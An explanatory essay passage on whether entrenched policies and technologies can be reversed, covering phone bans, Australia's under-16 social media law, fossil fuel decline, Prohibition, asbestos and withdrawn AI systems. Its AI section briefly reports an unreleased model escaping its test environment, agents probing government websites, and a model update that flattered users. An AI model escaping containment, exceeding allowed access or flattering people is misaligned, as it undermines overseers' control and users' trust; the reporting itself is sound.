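### Parents' pledges and school phone bans

Some parents have tried to delay smartphones together so that no family has to act alone. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign that began in 2017, asks families not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about 14. The pledge takes effect only when ten families with children in the same grade have signed. In Britain, two mothers started Smartphone Free Childhood as a WhatsApp group in 2024, and parents of more than 100,000 children signed its pledge within about a year. These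 pledges aren't binding, though, and children have strong reasons to ask their parents to break them.

A head teacher can remove phones from all pupils at once. France banned them in primary and lower secondary schools in 2018, and by the end of 2024 UNESCO had counted 79 education systems with a ban, about 40% of the total. The main resistance has come from parents who want to reach their children in an emergency.

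The largest randomised trial took place in higher education. In 2025 Alp Sungu, Pradeep Kumar Choudhury and Andreas Bjerre-Nielsen reported on nearly 17,000 students at ten Indian institutions, some of whom had to hand in their phones before class. Their grades rose by 0.086 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The weakest students gained most. Well-being did not clearly change, but students who experienced the ban became more supportive of restrictions.

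Results from schools are less consistent, and researchers have had to compare schools that chose their own rules:

- **England.** Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy (2016) studied 91 schools and found that test scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations after a ban, and by 0.14 among the lowest achievers.
- **Sweden.** Dany Kessel and colleagues (2020) repeated that analysis and found no effect on grades.
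- **Norway.** Sara Abrahamsson (2024) found less bullying, better grades for girls, and nearly 60% fewer specialist consultations for girls' psychological symptoms.
- **Florida.** David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025) found more suspensions in the first year, especially of Black students, and test scores about one percentile higher in the second.

The Norwegian health result is surprisingly large for a rule that applies only during school hours. In a study of 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools, Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) found no difference in mental well-being between pupils at schools with strict phone rules and those at schools with lenient ones. Pupils at the strict schools used their phones about 40 minutes less during the school day, but their total daily use was not significantly lower. A school ban can probably improve learning a little, but it doesn't end the trap, because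 pupils can use their phones again after school.

### Australia's minimum age of 16

Only a government can set the same rule for nearly all of a child's friends at once. In November 2024, Australia's parliament passed a law setting a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, with the support of both main parties. The age limit took effect on December 10, 2025. Parents' groups and News Corp's newspapers had campaigned for one. The large social media companies opposed it, as did more than 140 academics and child welfare specialists, who called it too blunt.

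The law puts the duty on companies, and children and parents face no penalty. According to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, companies must take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts. The regulator has focused on ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube, X, Reddit, Twitch and Kick. Children can still watch YouTube without logging in, and messaging services such as WhatsApp are exempt.

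Companies can infer a user's age from their activity, estimate it from a selfie or inspect an identity document, but they may not make a government document the only option. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Social media ban* that Meta's software scans posts for clues such as birthday parties and school grades.

eSafety found that some platforms let children repeat the same check until they passed. Suppose a selfie test wrongly passes a 15-year-old 20% of the time. If each attempt were independent, five attempts would give a 67% chance of getting through (1 − 0.8⁵). Many children never had to try. Among parents whose child still had an account, two-thirds said the platform had not yet asked for proof of age.

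Companies removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and another 310,000 by early March. According to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026), Meta alone had removed 1,536,000 by December 6, 2026, about twice the total it gave in August. These figures don't show how many children left, because one child may have had several accounts, some of them unused, and a child who opens a new account after losing the old one can be counted twice.

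Surveys are more informative:

| Measure | Before the law | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 8 to 15 with an account, according to parents | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| Under-16s with an account, in the official evaluation | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Under-16s using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who felt they were missing out by not having social media | 43.3% | 36.3% |

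The last three rows come from eSafety's two-year study of more than 4,000 children and families, which it is running with Stanford University. Most of the children used social media as often in March as before the law, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026). Some parents, especially those of girls and of children aged 10 to 12, had become less aware of what their children were doing online.

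An independent study in the British Medical Journal in June similarly reported that 85% of Australians aged 12 to 15 were still using restricted platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*). Many used their own accounts, while others used alternative or shared ones (Australian Herald, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*).

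It is too early to say whether the law has reduced children's use of social media by much, or whether any reduction will last. The official evaluation's figures cover only the first three months, when use fell by about four percentage points. The fall in the share of children who felt left out is a more hopeful sign, because that feeling keeps children on social media when their peers use it. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* reports that the government compares the law to a minimum drinking age. Teenagers break drinking laws too, but few people consider it normal for a 13-year-old to drink beer.

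Australia has responded to the evasion by raising the maximum fine for companies that break the law, which was originally A$49.5 million. In June the government proposed doubling it and letting the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails, according to *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026). By October the maximum was A$109.2 million, according to *澳大利亚准备起诉脸书、TikTok等五大平台，指控其违反未成年人社交媒体禁令* (凤凰网, 2026), though some later reports still gave the old figure. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said that month that she expected the regulator to sue over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, but it had not yet filed a case. To win, the regulator will have to prove that a company failed to take reasonable steps, which is harder than proving that children still have accounts.

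Meta says it is complying, but wants phone operating systems or app stores to check ages instead. That would give every app the same answer about a user's age and spare parents repeated checks. It would also move much of the work, and the blame for mistakes, to Apple and Google. Under either arrangement, some adults have to be checked too, because a company can't otherwise tell which users are children.

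Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, have also challenged the law in Australia's High Court, which heard their cases in November. They argue that the law violates the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution (ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026)). Reddit's lawyer called the law "ill thought out" (AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026)). The government's lawyer called it a modest and justified restriction.

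### Laws and proposals in other countries

More than 20 countries had introduced or proposed age restrictions by July 2026, but only five had restrictions in force, according to an AFP count in Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*. Ayobami (2026) reports in *Countries move to ban social media for children* that by mid-September seven countries had measures in place or due to take effect.

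The restrictions already in force vary widely. Since March, Brazil has required platforms to verify users' ages and link under-16s' accounts to a parent's, a much milder rule than Australia's. China had restricted minors' access for years before Australia acted.

The United Arab Emirates adopted a social media ban for under-15s in June (Tusing, *UAE bans social media for under-15s*, 2026). The same month, Britain announced a plan for an under-16 ban that would cover Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube (ABC News, *The UK is banning children's social media use*, 2026). French lawmakers scheduled a July 21 vote on a ban for under-15s, while the European Commission was awaiting expert advice on EU-wide rules (ARY News, *Countries move to ban social media for children*, 2026).

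*The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) points out that governments more often require companies to make their products safer for children than impose full bans, although bans get most of the attention. Such rules avoid the trap differently, by letting children stay in touch while companies remove features such as endless scrolling. They also leave the companies in control of the details.

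### The dispute over harm

The best-known case for withdrawal is *The Anxious Generation* (2024), by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. He argues that smartphones and social media replaced play and sleep in the early 2010s and made a generation of teenagers more anxious and depressed. The psychologist Jean Twenge had been making a similar argument since 2017. In a US government survey, the share of teenagers who had experienced major depression in the past year rose from about 8% in 2010 to 20% in 2021, and the rise was larger among girls. Haidt and Twenge say that no other explanation fits both the timing of the rise and its spread across several countries.

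Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed Haidt's book for Nature, replied that hundreds of researchers have looked for large effects and mostly found small or mixed ones. Unhappy teenagers may turn to social media, so a correlation doesn't show whether the unhappiness or the social media use came first. Changes in screening and diagnosis may also explain part of the rise in mental health problems in some records. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being.

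Haidt, Twenge and colleagues answered that this figure combines television, computers and social media, and doesn't separate girls from boys. They found a considerably stronger link for girls' use of social media alone. A small average could also conceal serious harm to a minority, or benefits to isolated children who find friends online.

Studies that test for cause and effect suggest that social media does modest harm, at least among adults. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, which raised their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Neither study covered children using today's apps, and effects of this size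 would explain only a small part of the rise in teenage depression.

The trap makes the dispute harder to settle, because an experiment that pays one person to quit leaves that person's friends online. Any benefit then comes with the loneliness of missing out. If Haidt is right that social media damages how a whole group spends its time, such experiments will understate the harm. Testing his claim requires removing social media from whole groups of children, but governments are reluctant to do this without evidence.

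Widespread evasion makes even Australia's law a poor test. Suppose quitting social media improves a child's well-being by 0.1 standard deviations. If use falls by only four percentage points, the national average rises by 0.004 standard deviations, far too little for a study of about 4,000 families to detect. Critics and supporters could then disagree about whether the ban had no effect or had never really been tried.

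When the evidence is uncertain, the outcome depends largely on which side has to prove its case. In 2024 a federal judge blocked a Utah law restricting minors' accounts, partly because the state had not shown that social media causes mental illness. The court that upheld the limits on leaded gasoline had not required such proof. Requiring proof favours whatever is already in use, even if many users would rather be without it. Parents and teachers had noticed a problem by the late 2010s, but premise 1 is met only when there is enough agreement that there was a mistake for somebody to act on it.

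Waiting for better evidence disadvantages the children who grow up in the meantime. eSafety will publish the results of its evaluation in stages until 2028. By the end of that year, Australians who were 13 when the law took effect will have turned 16, so it will no longer apply to them.

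## What predicts whether an entrenched policy or technology can be reversed

Countries have stopped using leaded gasoline in cars, but the internet still depends on IPv4. If certain features distinguish the cases people could reverse from those they couldn't, decision-makers could look for them before adopting something new. This would partly address the Collingridge dilemma, because some of these features are apparent long before any harm is.

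### Eight candidate predictors

The cases so far suggest eight features that might make reversal easier:

1. An affordable substitute. People can then stop using something without giving up much.
2. Visible and traceable harm. People who can see a harm and name its cause know what to demand. Lead in exhaust harmed people too gradually for most of them to do either.
3. Few actors who must agree. Each additional one can refuse, delay or ask for payment.
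4. Producers who can profit from the change. DuPont stopped defending CFCs once it was developing replacements to sell.
5. A default that ends the arrangement. Its defenders then have to win a vote to keep it.
6. Retained capability. People who still know how to work the other way can return to it quickly.
7. A short time in use. Fewer people have made plans or investments that depend on the arrangement.
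8. Weakly organised beneficiaries. They are less able to defend what they have.

### How fast countries have cut fossil fuels

The largest dataset relevant to these predictors covers electricity generation. For *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline* (2021), Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell searched the records of 105 countries and several world regions from 1960 to 2018. They found 245 ten-year periods in which the use of a fuel for power generation fell.

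They measured each fall as a share of total electricity supply. If a country generates 300 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year throughout a decade and its coal power drops from 120 to 60 TWh, this counts as a 20% decline, even though coal power has halved.

Small countries changed fastest. Ten of the 11 declines of more than 30% were in countries that generated less than 50 TWh a year. In systems of 100 to 1,000 TWh, nearly all declines were below 25%. The main exception was British coal, which fell by 30% between 2007 and 2017. In systems above 1,000 TWh, declines rarely exceeded 10%, though American coal fell by 19% between 2008 and 2018. Vinichenko and colleagues think large systems change slowly because they contain more kinds of power plant, more regions and more political interests, so the same pressure seldom affects all of them at once. This indirectly supports the third predictor, since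 size is only a rough guide to how many actors must agree.

The evidence for substitutes is more direct. Vinichenko and colleagues examined 43 declines in systems larger than 100 TWh. In most of the fastest, a country replaced a fossil fuel with nuclear power or with another fossil fuel, which let it keep much of the same equipment. Many followed the oil crises of the 1970s, when governments feared for their fuel supply.

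Growing demand makes substitution harder. The country in the example needs 60 TWh of new supply to replace its lost coal power, but if demand also grows by 30%, it needs 150 TWh.

Long use may even make a technology easier to reverse when its equipment wears out, because an owner loses less by closing an old plant that has already paid for itself. The average coal plant in the rich countries of the OECD was 31 years old when their recent decline in coal began, while the average plant in Asia was only 12 years old in 2020.

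The study is better evidence of how fast declines happen than of what causes them, because it analysed only periods in which use fell. Some of the declines were temporary. Declines were generally no faster, and often slower, when measured over twenty years rather than a shorter period, because use had grown before or after the fall.

### Research on deliberate decline

A good substitute may not be enough to displace an entrenched technology. Rosenbloom and Rinscheid (2020), in *Deliberate decline*, argue that innovation alone will not displace carbon-intensive systems, so governments also have to deliberately wind them down. In *Decline in carbon-intensive arrangements can help mitigate climate change*, they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how best to combine methods such as phase-outs and divestment.

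A chapter in Koretsky and Stegmaier's *Technologies in Decline* (2023) reviews 868 academic papers on environmental phase-outs and finds no widely accepted theory of how they work. The reviewers coded only titles, abstracts and keywords, so their figures measure what researchers have studied, not which phase-outs succeeded. The papers also cover a narrow range of subjects. Until 2005, 42% of them were about chemicals that damage the ozone layer, whose phase-out is one of the most successful.

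Another chapter describes Brussels, which controls only part of the problem of polluting cars. The region can keep them off its streets, but it can't ban their sale or abolish the national tax break for company cars, which account for 23% of the distance driven by Belgian cars. According to the book, an alternative can also prolong the use of an old technology instead of replacing it, as address sharing did for IPv4.

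Several studies follow the British coal industry over a long period. *Regime destabilisation as the flipside of energy transitions* (Turnheim and Geels, 2012) examines its decline from 1913 to 1997 as a political and cultural process as well as a technical and economic one. In their account of the earlier decades, *The destabilisation of existing regimes*, outside pressure builds, the industry responds, and its commitment to the old way of working gradually weakens.

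The last stage was much faster. According to Isoaho and Markard (2020), coal use fell within a few years once the industry's resistance collapsed. They attribute this to the failure of "clean coal" promises, the spread of wind power and pressure from government policy. The strength of an arrangement's defenders can therefore change a great deal, so a prediction based on it should state the period it applies to.

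### How policies create their own supporters

Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the ways a policy changes the politics around it. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) explains that one way policy feedback makes reversal harder is by giving people something to defend. For example, after Congress first made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organised to demand more.

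People also make commitments that depend on a policy, which makes the policy harder to reverse. Under Social Security, the US state pension system, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. If the government switched to private savings accounts, a worker who had been paying $5,000 a year would have to keep paying it to support people who had already retired, while saving another $5,000 for their own retirement. Pierson thinks this double payment made privatisation unthinkable for Ronald Reagan. Britain's earnings-related state pension was much newer because governments had kept changing the plans, so Margaret Thatcher could move a good deal of provision to the private sector.

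The comparison supports the seventh predictor, a short time in use. Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) illustrates the idea with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the share of red rises from 50% to about 67%. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, drawing a red one raises the share only from 50% to about 50.5%. Early draws therefore largely settle the final mix.

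Feedback can also work against a policy, as when American companies formed new lobbying groups in response to the regulations of the early 1970s. Pierson acknowledged that his evidence consisted of examples and that nobody knew how common feedback effects were. Freitas-Groff's referendum data suggest that many laws last without such effects because people stop paying attention.

### Scoring the earlier cases

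The table scores 16 of the earlier cases on the eight predictors and the four senses of reversal. Y means yes, P means partly, and N means no. A dash means the question doesn't apply or has no clear answer. For shipbuilding, plutonium-238 and the two nuclear exits, reversal means restarting or continuing work that the country had decided to end or had allowed to lapse. "Under 10 years" refers to the arrangement's age when people tried to reverse it or when its deadline came.

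| Arrangement | Substitute | Visible harm | Few actors | Producers gain | Ends by default | Ability kept | Under 10 years | Weak defenders | Authority ended | Use ended | Capability restored | Effects undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British income tax, 1816 | Y | Y | Y | – | Y | Y | N | Y | Y | Y | – | – |
| US wartime price controls | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | P | Y | Y | Y | – |
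| Larger child tax credit | Y | N | Y | – | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | – | Y |
| US emergency over Iran | Y | N | Y | – | P | Y | N | N | N | N | – | – |
| US tax cuts of 2017 | Y | N | Y | – | Y | Y | Y | N | N | N | – | – |
| Section 702 surveillance | P | P | Y | – | Y | P | N | N | P | N | – | N |
| Leaded gasoline in US cars | Y | P | Y | P | N | Y | N | N | Y | Y | – | N |
| CFCs | Y | P | P | Y | N | P | N | N | Y | Y | – | P |
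| ARPANET's first protocol | Y | N | Y | – | Y | Y | N | Y | Y | Y | – | – |
| Halt to US plutonium-238 | Y | P | Y | – | N | Y | N | Y | – | Y | P | – |
| Sweden's nuclear exit | Y | N | Y | P | N | Y | N | P | Y | P | P | N |
| COBOL in government | P | Y | P | P | N | P | N | Y | – | P | – | – |
| IPv4 | P | N | N | P | N | Y | N | Y | – | N | – | – |
| Loss of US merchant shipbuilding | N | P | N | N | N | P | N | P | – | N | N | – |
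| Germany's nuclear exit | N | Y | N | N | N | N | Y | N | N | N | N | N |
| Social media for under-16s, Australia | P | P | P | N | N | Y | N | N | Y | N | – | – |

Of the six laws and powers at the top, the three that ended had weak or divided defenders, and the three still in use had strong ones. No other factor separates the two groups. An expiry date does not, since both the child tax credit and the 2017 tax cuts had one.

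The ten technologies and industries follow a different pattern. All five with an affordable substitute were at least partly reversed, compared with one of the other five (COBOL). CFCs count among the first five because their replacements turned out to cost less or only slightly more, according to RMI's *Making deep decarbonization a reality*. The number of actors also mattered. Reversal at least partly succeeded in all four cases where one body could impose the change, and in none of the three that needed wide agreement. But leaded gasoline and CFCs were reversed despite organised opposition, and IPv4 remains in use without a lobby defending it.

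Visible harm and age predicted reversal less well than one might expect. Germany's leaders openly call its nuclear exit a mistake, yet the exit stands, so visible harm is not enough to ensure reversal. Only four of the 16 arrangements were under ten years old, and two of those survived.

None of the eight predictors helps much in judging whether people can undo the effects of a policy or technology. Lead and CFCs have similar scores, but the harm they cause differs in how far it can be undone because of chemical and biological factors that the predictors don't cover.

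All of this evidence is weaker than a table makes it look. A column filled in by coin tosses would have a 1 in 64 chance of sorting all six laws correctly. With seven usable columns, the chance that at least one would do so by luck is about 10%. Famous cases may also differ from typical ones.

Knowing the outcome also makes the scoring less reliable. In 1980 a fair observer might have given CFCs an N for substitutes, because chemical companies had not yet developed good ones for refrigeration. Germany scores N for few actors because a restart would need the consent of owners and regulators as well as parliament. Someone who didn't know the outcome might have given it the same score as Sweden.

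The predictors also tend to occur together. Among the technologies, the columns for substitutes and few actors are nearly identical, so the table can't show which matters more. A substitute may reduce the number of objectors and give producers something to sell.

### A test on Prohibition and asbestos

A fairer test of these patterns uses cases they were not drawn from. The patterns predict that a law will be reversed if its defenders are weak, and that a technology will be reversed if there is an affordable substitute and one body can impose the change.

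The national ban on alcohol in the United States took effect in January 1920. Its main defender, the Anti-Saloon League, was then one of the country's most powerful lobbies, so anyone judging by the strength of the ban's defenders in the early 1920s would have predicted that it would last. By 1932 the League was short of money and had lost its most effective leader, and someone using the same test would have correctly predicted repeal.

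Several other predictors favoured repeal. The public could see the gangs and the poisonous bootleg liquor. States could return to licensing and taxing alcohol, and some brewers had stayed in business by making malt syrup and nearly alcohol-free beer. The Depression had cut income tax revenue sharply, so the government wanted to tax alcohol, and wealthy opponents of the ban hoped that doing so would lower their own taxes.

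Prohibition looked hard to repeal because so many actors had to agree. Repeal needed two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and 36 of the 48 states, so any 13 states could have blocked it. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had helped to write the ban, said that repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Yet the states ratified repeal in less than ten months in 1933. Congress had asked them to use elected conventions, which avoided state legislatures where rural supporters of the ban were strong. A large number of actors is an obstacle only if enough of them disagree, and by then most voters wanted repeal.

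Repealing Prohibition did not fully restore the earlier situation. Mississippi kept its own ban on alcohol until 1966. Americans drank less than half as much in 1934 as they had before Prohibition, partly because they were poorer. Consumption did not return to its earlier peak until around the early 1970s.

Asbestos resembles leaded gasoline on most predictors. It had been widely used for decades, an organised industry defended it, and affordable substitutes existed for most products. The EPA could ban it without a new law. The pattern therefore predicts that a ban would succeed.

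In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA ordered a phased ban on most asbestos products. Two years later, a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, ruling that the agency had not shown it to be the least burdensome way of reducing the risk. The court that upheld the limits on lead in 1976 had applied a different law and accepted less proof. The burden of proof decided the asbestos case, but none of the eight predictors covers it.

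The prediction about asbestos use was right, but the reason was lawsuits, which are also missing from the list. American consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred by 2020, and most of that fall came before the court's ruling. Sick workers had sued the manufacturers, and the largest, Johns-Manville, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. The lawsuits were effective partly because mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, has few causes other than asbestos, so victims could trace their illness to it. The history differs in other countries, and world production still exceeds a million tonnes a year.

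Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016, and in March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that the United States still imported. The main remaining users were eight chlorine plants, and the EPA gave their owners at least five years to convert them, and up to 12 in some cases. Industry groups challenged the rule in the same appeals court that had overturned the first ban. In June 2025 the EPA said it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped that plan a month later, which left the ban in force while the lawsuit continued.

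Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure to asbestos. It killed about 2,500 Americans in 1999 and about 2,600 in 2015, although the country had almost stopped using asbestos by 2015. Many older buildings still contain asbestos.

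## AI deployments withdrawn so far, and where the historical comparison breaks down

Governments, companies and laboratories have already withdrawn some AI systems, so there is direct evidence about revisiting AI deployments. That evidence covers only a few years, and many of the government systems were simple programs that few people would call AI today.

### Automated decisions that governments cancelled

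*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Eighteen of these cases were bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition, that apparently came before any use. Agencies stopped three systems during development and nine after a trial. The other 31 were already in use.

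Most cancellations had more than one cause:

| Factor in the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Official doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action, including new local bans | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
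| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| The supplier's decision to withdraw it | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Once a system was running, it often took outside pressure to get it cancelled. Of the 31 systems cancelled after being used, 17 had drawn critical media coverage and 18 had faced a government review or a legal challenge. In many cases the public learned that a system existed only when journalists reported on it. The German state of Baden-Württemberg did better by inviting an independent evaluation while it was still trialling PRECOBS, a program that predicts burglaries, and the results informed its decision to stop.

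The study can't show how often governments withdraw such systems, because it covered only withdrawals and few governments publish a list of the systems they use. It also probably exaggerates the media's role, because it relied on public records and experts' recollections, and a system that an agency quietly dropped would be hard to find that way.

Some harmful systems ran for years. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 accusations that the program had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong.

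### Robodebt, from the first warning to repayment

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office had only annual totals, so the program spread each total evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other six. The annual total was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The person therefore seemed to have hidden A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight on benefits, and had to disprove this or repay the money.

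The main dates come from an investigation of six people involved, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), with some details from the legal journal LSJ and The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging income this way may not be consistent with social security law |
| March 2015 | A cabinet committee approves the scheme from a paper that does not mention averaging |
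| December 2016 | The scheme is sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, and public criticism grows |
| January 2017 | The department pauses the scheme to make improvements |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman finds that it complies with the law, and it resumes |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that aspects of averaging are unlawful |
| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts from averaged income alone |
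| November 2020 | The government settles a class action and agrees to repay A$751 million |
| June 2026 | A court approves another A$475 million in compensation |

Refunds began in July 2020, more than five and a half years after the first legal warning. Premise 1 held, since lawyers identified the problem before the scheme existed. Premise 2 failed because the people who could have stopped the scheme either did not know about the legal advice or did not act on it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the cabinet paper, and that another, Serena Wilson, had misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 review. The commission cleared the other four people of corruption.

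The 2017 pause looked like a genuine review, but it ended up protecting the scheme, because ministers could now cite the Ombudsman's approval.

According to the University of Sydney (2023), Australia's robodebt scheme raised 794,000 unlawful debts against about 526,000 people. Some went hungry and some killed themselves. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The latest compensation averages about A$3,800 each for roughly 125,000 claimants. The government plans to pass a law so that these payments don't count as income for tax and benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

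### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed the older GPT-4o model from ChatGPT. Many users protested that the new model was colder. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one user who wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that Sam Altman had restored GPT-4o for all paying users by August 12. He promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat.

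On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, which gave users 15 days. Some business customers kept it until April 3. By then OpenAI had let users adjust the warmth of its newer models, which made them a closer substitute. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates the model's popularity, because most users don't pay and couldn't choose it. If one user in 20 paid, about 2% of paying users still chose it on a given day.

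The campaign to save GPT-4o was still active in October, when OpenAI was about to withdraw the earliest version available to software developers. One supporter proposed that the company publish the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, so that OpenAI would not have to keep running the model itself (量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026)). In November users made similar complaints about the coming retirement of GPT-5.6 (Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026)).

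OpenAI retired GPT-4o mainly because it had newer products, not because it had decided the model was dangerous. But by the end of 2025, several families had sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their relatives to kill themselves. If a company concludes that a popular model is harmful, some of the people it most wants to protect may fight hardest to keep it.

### Companies that brought people back

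In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told 45 customer service workers that it no longer needed their jobs because an AI voice system had cut calls by 2,000 a week. Their union said calls were rising and managers were answering phones themselves. The bank apologised in August and let the workers stay.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made a smaller reversal. In early 2024 it said its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again, starting with a trial of two. Klarna restored the option of talking to a person but did not reduce its use of AI. That November it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

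It is hard to say how common such reversals are. In a 2025 Orgvue survey of more than 1,000 senior managers, 39% said they had made employees redundant because of AI, and 55% of those said they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. Those managers did not necessarily reverse the redundancies, and Orgvue sells workforce planning software meant to prevent such mistakes.

Both cases are also easy tests of premise 3, that people can rebuild the alternative. The Commonwealth Bank acted before most of the staff had gone, and many people can learn to answer customers' questions within weeks. The cases therefore provide little evidence about rebuilding a workforce of engineers or surgeons.

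### Training pauses and a promise that changed

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice in 2026. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company paused this training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. It paused again from September 20 to October 1. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that this second pause came after OpenAI's agents probed government websites in unexpected ways.

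Training then resumed without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Under this rule, training would stop by default unless somebody had made a case for continuing. But if OpenAI writes and approves its own documents, the rule has the same weakness as a national emergency that the president can renew alone.

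OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, Reuters reported in September. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

These decisions show that a leading laboratory can notice a problem and stop. But the pauses lasted about two weeks each, and the shelved model had a successor within two months, so none of these decisions tested whether the company would give up a large advantage. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September Altman discussed a longer voluntary pause with rival laboratories, and that agreement may be difficult.

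Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards, even if competitors did not pause. In February 2026 it dropped the unilateral commitment, arguing that a pause would achieve little if less careful competitors kept going. This may have been the right decision, but it shows that a company can revise a promise to stop as easily as it can revise a deployment, and is most likely to do so when keeping the promise would be expensive. Outsiders can rely on such a promise only if the company needs somebody else's consent to change it.

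### Released weights

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because the model ran on computers under its control. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up that power. Anyone can download the file, run it offline, modify it and pass it on. The publisher can delete its own copy or change the licence for later versions, but it cannot find or disable the copies other people hold.

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2, then took it down within about a day because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. People had already downloaded the weights and soon reposted them.

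An organisation that uses an open model can still stop using it, but removing it may be slow. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were adopting Chinese open models so widely that removing them later would take years, according to The Record. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. A company may have trained the model further on its own data and built products around how it behaves, or it may use a supplier's software without knowing which model it contains. But many programs can switch models by changing a few settings, and the chairs were arguing for restrictions, so their estimate is probably too high for ordinary uses and more realistic for sensitive infrastructure.

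Open weights also protect users from the supplier, since neither a foreign government nor a company can take them away. This is why GPT-4o's supporters want them. Users can keep running a model that was withdrawn by mistake, but no one can recall a model that was released by mistake.

### Reasons AI may be easier to reverse

Developers can reproduce a model exactly from a saved copy of its weights, whereas the surviving records for Fogbank were not enough to reproduce that material. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of withdrawing it. Earlier, in April 2025, it had released an update that made the same model flatter users and begun removing it three days later. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists.

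A stored model only lets people return to an earlier AI system. A hospital that wants to go back to using radiologists can do so only if radiologists are still available. An old model may also work badly with newer software, or have security weaknesses that attackers have since learned to exploit.

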